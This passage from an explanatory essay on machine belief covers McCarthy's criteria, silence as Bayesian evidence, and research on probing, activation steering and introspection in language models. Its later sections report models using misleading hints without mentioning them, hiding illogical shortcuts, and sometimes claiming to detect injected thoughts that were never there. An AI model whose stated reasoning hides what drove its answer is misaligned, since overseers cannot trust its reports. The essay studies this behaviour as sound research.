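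By the internal-state test, the lookup machine knows the tally it prints, since it can reach the answer "three" only if its input contains three 1s. Its report is wrong when it describes its own processing. If we change the stored answer to "I counted three", the machine will print this without having counted. Block's larger machine would likewise print "I have been thinking about your question" whenever the stored conversation contained that line.

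### When to ascribe a belief to a machine

Since reports are neither necessary nor sufficient for belief, we need another basis for saying what a machine believes. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. It can be useful even if we have the whole program, because we may be unable to observe the machine's current state, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow.

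McCarthy suggested judging a whole scheme that assigns beliefs to the machine's states, rather than defining each belief separately. A good scheme includes the obvious consequences of the beliefs it assigns, is as consistent as possible, and has beliefs change in response to observation and reasoning. It explains the machine's behaviour as an attempt to achieve its goals. It also assigns no more beliefs than it needs to account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes, so it assigns none to a stone. If several schemes are about equally good, the machine has only the beliefs that all of them assign to it.

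One of his criteria is that any assertions a machine makes should be among its beliefs, unless we have reason to ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. The criterion doesn't require a machine to assert everything it believes.

McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat, which can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He agreed that we don't need beliefs to understand a thermostat, but thought its simplicity made clear what ascribing them involves. Suppose someone cuts the wires between the thermostat and the furnace. The thermostat still responds to the temperature as before, and McCarthy would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so may help us repair the system. The first premise is true of this thermostat if suitable conditions include intact wires, but the second is false.

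McCarthy contrasts this with a fault in his own house. The upstairs was too hot because a valve had stuck and the controller couldn't turn off the hot water. The controller couldn't report this, but he also saw no reason to say that it knew, because nothing in its state depended on whether its attempt to close the valve had succeeded. Both devices were silent, but we can tell them apart by checking what their internal states respond to.

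McCarthy acknowledged that these criteria are vague, but he expected that two very different schemes would rarely fit a real system equally well, just as a long cryptogram rarely has two solutions. That is more convincing for a complicated program than for a thermostat, for which he offered two schemes and couldn't say which was better. For the counting machine, a scheme that includes only "The tally is odd" and "The tally is even" explains everything it prints. But to explain how the strokes accumulate and how long the machine takes to check them, we have to mention the tally itself. McCarthy's criteria therefore give some support to ascribing a belief about the tally, though the machine does so little else that the word "belief" adds almost nothing to a description of the strokes.

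### How much silence counts as evidence

Silence can lower the probability that a system holds a belief without ruling the belief out. Suppose 100 systems believe p and 100 don't, and the non-believers never report p. If believers stay silent 90% of the time, 90 believers and all 100 non-believers will be silent. The probability that a silent system believes p is then 90/190, or about 0.47, only slightly below the initial 0.5. If believers stay silent only 5% of the time, 5 believers and 100 non-believers will be silent, and the probability falls to 5/105, or about 0.05.

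In general, let b be the probability of belief before we observe the silence, s the probability that a believer stays silent, and n the probability that a non-believer does. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(belief, given silence) = bs / (bs + (1 − b)n).

The examples above assume that n is 1, which means that only believers ever report p and a single report is conclusive. The lookup table shows that this assumption can be wrong. If non-believers sometimes say p too, silence is weaker evidence against belief, and it can even be evidence for it. An employee who knows that his company is about to be sold may avoid the subject, while colleagues who don't believe it joke that it has been sold. If 90% of believers and 60% of non-believers say nothing, silence raises the probability of belief from 0.5 to 0.6.

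Asking again helps only if a believer that stayed silent once might answer the next time. Suppose the probability of belief starts at 0.5, non-believers are always silent, and each believer has a fresh 90% chance of staying silent every time we ask. After twenty silences in a row, the probability of belief falls to about 0.11. Now suppose instead that 90% of believers have no routine for reporting p, and the other 10% always report it. The first silence lowers the probability to about 0.47, and the next nineteen leave it there. Machines often fit the second case, because a routine that is missing from the machine's table the first time we ask will be missing every time.

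So the evidence depends mainly on s, and we can't learn s by watching one silent system. We could estimate it from similar systems that we know believe p, an idea behind some experiments on language models. For a machine as simple as the counting machine, we can read s from its table. The machine never reports a tally, whatever the tally is, so s and n are both 1 and its silence leaves the probability unchanged.

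## Experiments on language models that hold more than they say

A language model is a program that continues a text. It calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To calculate the probabilities, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers that each transform them. The model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed after training, determine how each layer does this.

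A language model's activations correspond to a Turing machine's internal state, its weights to the machine's table of rules, and the tokens it picks to the machine's output. The correspondence is loose, because a Turing machine cannot reread a write-only output tape, but a language model rereads its own text before it picks each new token and can use that text as scratch paper. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, much as Turing's machines kept rough notes, except that people can read these notes. The activations are much harder to read, because researchers who run a model can record all of them but nobody fully knows what they mean.

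A language model's token probabilities could count as either output or internal state. The model calculates them before it picks a token, and someone chatting with it usually sees only the token, but a researcher with a copy of the model can read them all. How much a model holds without reporting can depend on whether we count these probabilities as output.

### Correct answers that a model almost never gives

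In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three fairly small models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain vehicle. For each question, they collected up to 1,000 different answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and had the model score them all. They measured knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and counting how often the correct one scored higher.

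The score can be external or internal. An external score uses only the model's probabilities, either the probability that it generates the answer or the probability that, when asked whether the answer is correct, it says that it is. An internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations that the question and answer produce and turns it into a probability that the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

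One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma's scores were as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
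| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranks both correct answers above all the others. It still gives "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, and it would reject every answer if we used it to judge each one separately. Gekhman and colleagues use "perfect knowledge" to mean the ability to rank a correct answer above the incorrect ones, which requires less than being confident that it is true.

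The probe beat the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers that the model generated was correct. In some of these cases, which made up 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first once the researchers had added it. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 0.01.

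An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 37% chance of never turning up in 1,000 attempts, so the model can still produce some of these answers, though rarely. As with the counting machine's tally, the model "cannot" report them only in the weak sense that its current program hardly ever prints them. Another program could answer more accurately using the same activations. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 generated answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

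### Whether the probe does the work

A probe is an extractor, so it may compute the answer itself, as the extractor that factored 8633 did, instead of reading what the model has computed. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) lists several versions of this criticism. A probe's success depends on its capacity and on how much data it is trained on. It can also rely on superficial clues in the text, or find information that the model never uses.

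In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe itself contributes to its accuracy. For example, to test whether a model's activations encode whether each word is a noun or a verb, we train one probe on the real labels and another of the same kind on labels assigned to each word at random. The random labels are unrelated to anything the model has learned about grammar, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising which word got which label. If it does almost as well as the first, we learn little about the model from the first probe's success.

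Gekhman and colleagues don't report a control task of this kind, but they took other precautions. They trained the probe on separate questions and removed any that might reveal a tested fact. A probe with no training data on the Volvo B58 can't have memorised who makes it. They also trained the probe mainly on questions the model could answer, pairing a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. Otherwise, it might have learned to detect whether a question was familiar to the model rather than which answer was correct. The objection that the probe works out the answer by itself is therefore weak for facts like these, but it is stronger when the text contains everything needed for the answer, as in logic or arithmetic.

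Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied such a case. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, sets of premises and asked it whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did follow, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit. The model answered "YES" every time. Its answers carried no information about which conclusions were valid, yet a probe on its activations could tell them apart with a score of 0.96. (This score is the chance that a valid conclusion, picked at random, ranks above an invalid one. Guessing would give 0.5.)

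Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a logical structure left out of its training, to check that it wasn't merely recognising familiar arguments. A method based on shared words scored only 0.76. Shuffling the labels within each structure confirmed that the result was very unlikely to be due to chance.

They then looked for the point at which the verdict disappeared. Just before it answers, the model gives "YES" and "NO" a score each, and it answers "YES" if the margin (the "YES" score minus the "NO" score) is above zero. The margins ranked the conclusions with a score of 0.89, without any probe. But all the margins were above zero, so the model answered "YES" every time. Raising the threshold above zero increased its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt, which doesn't require looking inside the model, did about as well.

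For the largest model tested, with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008. So someone who can see the probabilities behind the chosen word, and not just the word itself, can recover most of this "hidden" verdict.

A badly placed threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because moving a threshold doesn't change how the answers are ranked, and they had compared their probe with the model's probabilities. Villuri and colleagues report a more serious problem for studies of this type. They found that when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text did as well as probes or better. Gekhman and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a classifier, so some of what their probe detects could be visible in the wording of the answers.

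Probes sometimes find little. Villuri and colleagues also described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. On long paths, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54, so there was almost nothing to extract. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59.

### Changing the activations

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. We can test this by changing the part of the activations that seems to encode a fact. If the model's answer changes accordingly, the model was using that part. We used the same test on the secret in Schnorr's machine.

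Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used interventions to separate what a model can put into words from what it can't. They worked at the AI company Anthropic, mostly with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change to the activations makes the model more likely to say that token, either now or later. They averaged this over a thousand texts, so that the result would reflect a general readiness to say the word and not its use in one sentence. They call the method the "Jacobian lens", after the matrix of derivatives that it averages,

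J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h stands for the activations at one layer and h_final for those at the last layer. Multiplying the activations by J gives an estimate of their usual effect on the last layer, and the model's own final step turns this into a list of words. The part of the activations that a small number of these word-patterns can reproduce is the "J-space". It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

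Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The word "spider" doesn't appear in the text or the answer, but it appears in the lens's readout from the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6", so it had used an intermediate step that it never printed.

To find out whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations, the researchers split each concept's pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. For example, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and replaced one part or the other of that sport's pattern with the matching part of a different sport's pattern.

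| Part swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 59% of trials |
| Outside the J-space | 5% of trials |

The outside part contained about 93% of the pattern's variation, so its size can't explain why it had so little effect. When the researchers held the J-space at its original values, the 5% fell to zero. In a similar test with 90 questions that need an unspoken step, like the spider question, swapping the inside part redirected the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part redirected it in 28%, and in 6% when the J-space was held fixed.

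The result for naming a sport is partly built into the method, because the lens selects patterns for their effect on the words the model produces. The result for unspoken steps is more informative, because the method doesn't guarantee that a model will reason with the same patterns it uses to produce words.

Some information guides the model's output without passing through the J-space. In one experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

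The clearest example involves counting characters. When a model continues a text whose lines are about equal in length, it breaks its own lines at about the same point, so it must have some measure of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens's readout while the model did this, and altering the patterns for numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed its answer to "65".

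While the model is only breaking lines, it passes the use test for the line's length but doesn't have the length in a form it can state. At that stage the information resembles one of Stich's subdoxastic states, which serve one process and aren't available for general reasoning. Unlike the grammar rules that a person knows but can't state, the length becomes available when someone asks for it. The model's current task, rather than its program, prevents it from reporting the length, so its failure to state the length before being asked isn't evidence that it lacks the information.

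An unvoiced objection is closer to the withheld beliefs of Putnam's X-worlders. Gurnee and colleagues found out which of two options the model preferred, for example better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then began its answer with the other one. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, far more than when they began the answer with the preferred option. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the option they had given it. When they began its answer with a factual mistake, or with a choice that plainly didn't suit the person, it nearly always corrected this or stopped. A single word is weak evidence of a belief, but it shows that the model registers some conflict it doesn't mention.

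The lens can detect a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it, so a concept that takes several words may look like something the model can't say even when it can. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised plan might bypass the J-space. An empty readout therefore can't prove that a model lacks a thought.

The method is new, and independent tests are at an early stage. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Anthropic invited commentary from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that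 Anthropic was still revising its report while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore closer to a prepublication review than to a replication.

### Asking a model what is in its activations

In these experiments, researchers inspect the activations while the model answers questions about something else. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead asked models about the activations themselves. Their answers are hard to check because models have learned from a great deal of human writing about inner life and can plausibly describe their own whether or not the description is accurate. Lindsey therefore changed the activations and tested whether the models detected the change.

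He first recorded a model's activations when someone asked it to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference was a pattern for the concept of dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern in some trials but not others, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. He did this with 50 words and several Claude models. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to have noticed something *before* it mentioned the word. Without this last condition, the model could have written about dust first and then inferred from its own words that the injected thought was about dust.

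Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. To check whether injections made the model more inclined to say "yes" in general, he repeated them with unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The number of "yes" answers didn't rise.

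Lindsey set four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, depend causally on that state, and not be inferred from the model's own text. It must also come from an internal representation of the state *as* a state, rather than merely translate the state into words. Putnam's machine, which prints "I am in state A" because it is in state A, meets the first three conditions but not the last. Lindsey grants that he has only indirect evidence that models meet the last. To answer "yes" when asked whether a thought such as "dust" has been injected, the model has to register that something is unusual, and an impulse to say "dust" would not be enough.

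The 80% of trials in which the model failed to report the concept matter just as much for the argument from silence, because Lindsey knew the concept was there. Sometimes the model denied any injected thought in words that the injection had plainly influenced. After he injected "ocean", for example, it said that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

The experiment lets us estimate how often a system fails to report something it contains. If half of all trials include an injection, the model fails to report 80% of them, and it never makes a false report, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that a trial without a report included an injection is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, only slightly below the initial 0.5. A correct report is strong evidence of an injection. These figures apply only to injected concepts under Lindsey's best settings. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing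 anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Training also affects whether a model reports its internal state. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in these exercises, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better, but some of those versions often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. We therefore can't tell from the rate of reports alone whether a silent model is unable to detect its state or just reluctant to talk about it.

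Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some of the failures may have occurred because most of what Lindsey injected was in a form that the model can't easily put into words. They built concepts as Lindsey did and again separated each into parts inside and outside the J-space. Injecting the inside part produced reports nearly as often as injecting the word's own pattern from the lens, while the outside part produced few, even at several times the strength. Their report rates aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's, though, because they began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and left the model to supply the word.

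*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) continues this line of work with a prompt that tells the model that half the trials are controls. It separately grades whether the model detects a thought, whether it also identifies the thought, and whether it can name the concept when it must answer. The last test resembles the forced guesses that revealed blindsight in D.B.

### Hints that a model uses but does not mention

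A model can move some of its work from its activations into its written reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model's performance on mathematical problems fell much less if it could write out its steps. Turing made the same point about the clerk, whose written note can replace his state of mind. However, a model's written steps may not show what led it to its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models hints and checked whether the models mentioned the ones that had changed their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the reasoning and the final answer separately, using 12 open models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the result. In 55.4% of the cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. The model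 mentioned the hint in neither place in 11.8% of cases, and in both places in the remaining 32% or so.

The hint was therefore missing from the answer in about two-thirds of the cases, and from both the answer and the reasoning in about one in eight. The gap between reasoning and answers varied widely across models and kinds of hint. The models reported most of the hints if we count their reasoning as output, but only about a third if we count it as notes on the work tape. Even then, they had put most of the unreported hints into words and could have copied them into their answers.

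The cases where the model doesn't mention the hint anywhere are harder to interpret. The hint passed the use test, because it changed what the model did. But a model can use a hint without any internal record of having used it, just as the kart that hits a wall and corrects its course doesn't represent the fact that it responded to the wall. A model that doesn't mention a hint may be withholding what it knows about its own reasoning, or it may not have that knowledge, and we can't tell which from the text alone. An experiment would have to look in the activations for a representation of the hint's *influence*, then change that representation to see whether the model's account of its reasoning changed too.

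Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle the question either. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines answers in which models took an illogical shortcut without admitting it. In a separate session, the researchers asked each model to look for illogical steps in its earlier reasoning. Out of 69 answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found such a step in all 13 where people had confirmed a mistake, but it also raised false alarms on 40 others, which makes finding all 13 less impressive. Recognising a mistake on a second reading also doesn't show that the model had recognised it while writing, just as confirming that 89 × 97 is 8633 doesn't show that a machine could have found the factors.
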